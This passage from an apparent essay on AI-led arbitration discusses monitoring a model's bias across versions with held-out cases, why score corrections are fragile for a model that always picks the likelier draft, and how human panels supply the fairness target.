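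These tests cover a model at one moment, but developers keep updating models. An operator should therefore also track results by type of party, comparing large firms with small ones, first-time users with returning ones, and claimants with respondents. Research on repeat players in arbitration shows that win rates can also move because the disputes have changed. To tell whether a shift comes from the model or the disputes, the operator can keep a fixed set of, say, 1,000 old cases out of training and run every new version on it. If sellers' share of wins in that set jumps from 49 percent to 70, new claims can't be the reason.

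### Is a model's bias easier to fix than a jury's?

Supporters of AI adjudication can reply that nobody could do most of this with a jury. Even with millions of votes, Kwan and colleagues could only roughly estimate the gap between Taobao's buyers and sellers. A successful correction to a model also applies to every later case, whereas a platform has to train each new juror separately.

This is largely right about measurement, but correction is harder than it sounds, at least for a model that always gives the likelier answer. The seller's draft trails by 0.04 points in the pool with 80 percent buyers and leads by 0.08 in the balanced pool, so the exact correction is to add 0.12 to the score of every seller's draft in the class. If the developer adds only 0.03, the seller still always loses, and if the developer adds 0.05, the seller always wins. No adjustment of the scores can make such a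 model decide about half of these cases for sellers. With a softer setting, such as τ = 0.1, the seller wins 48 percent of the time when the developer adds 0.03 and 52 percent when the developer adds 0.05, so a small mistake in the correction has only a small effect.

The correction also needs a target, and the 52 percent target comes from people. If buyers and sellers on the balanced panel share a prejudice, the corrected model will reproduce it. A role swap can expose a shared prejudice against large sellers as a group because it doesn't depend on the panel, but it can't show how much weight a photo of a label deserves.

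Finally, somebody has to want to run the tests. Sellers on Taobao could see that most jurors were buyers and complained, which helped end the jury's role in disputes with customers. The parties to an AI-led arbitration can't know who chose between the drafts that trained the model, or whether anyone did, unless the provider tells them.
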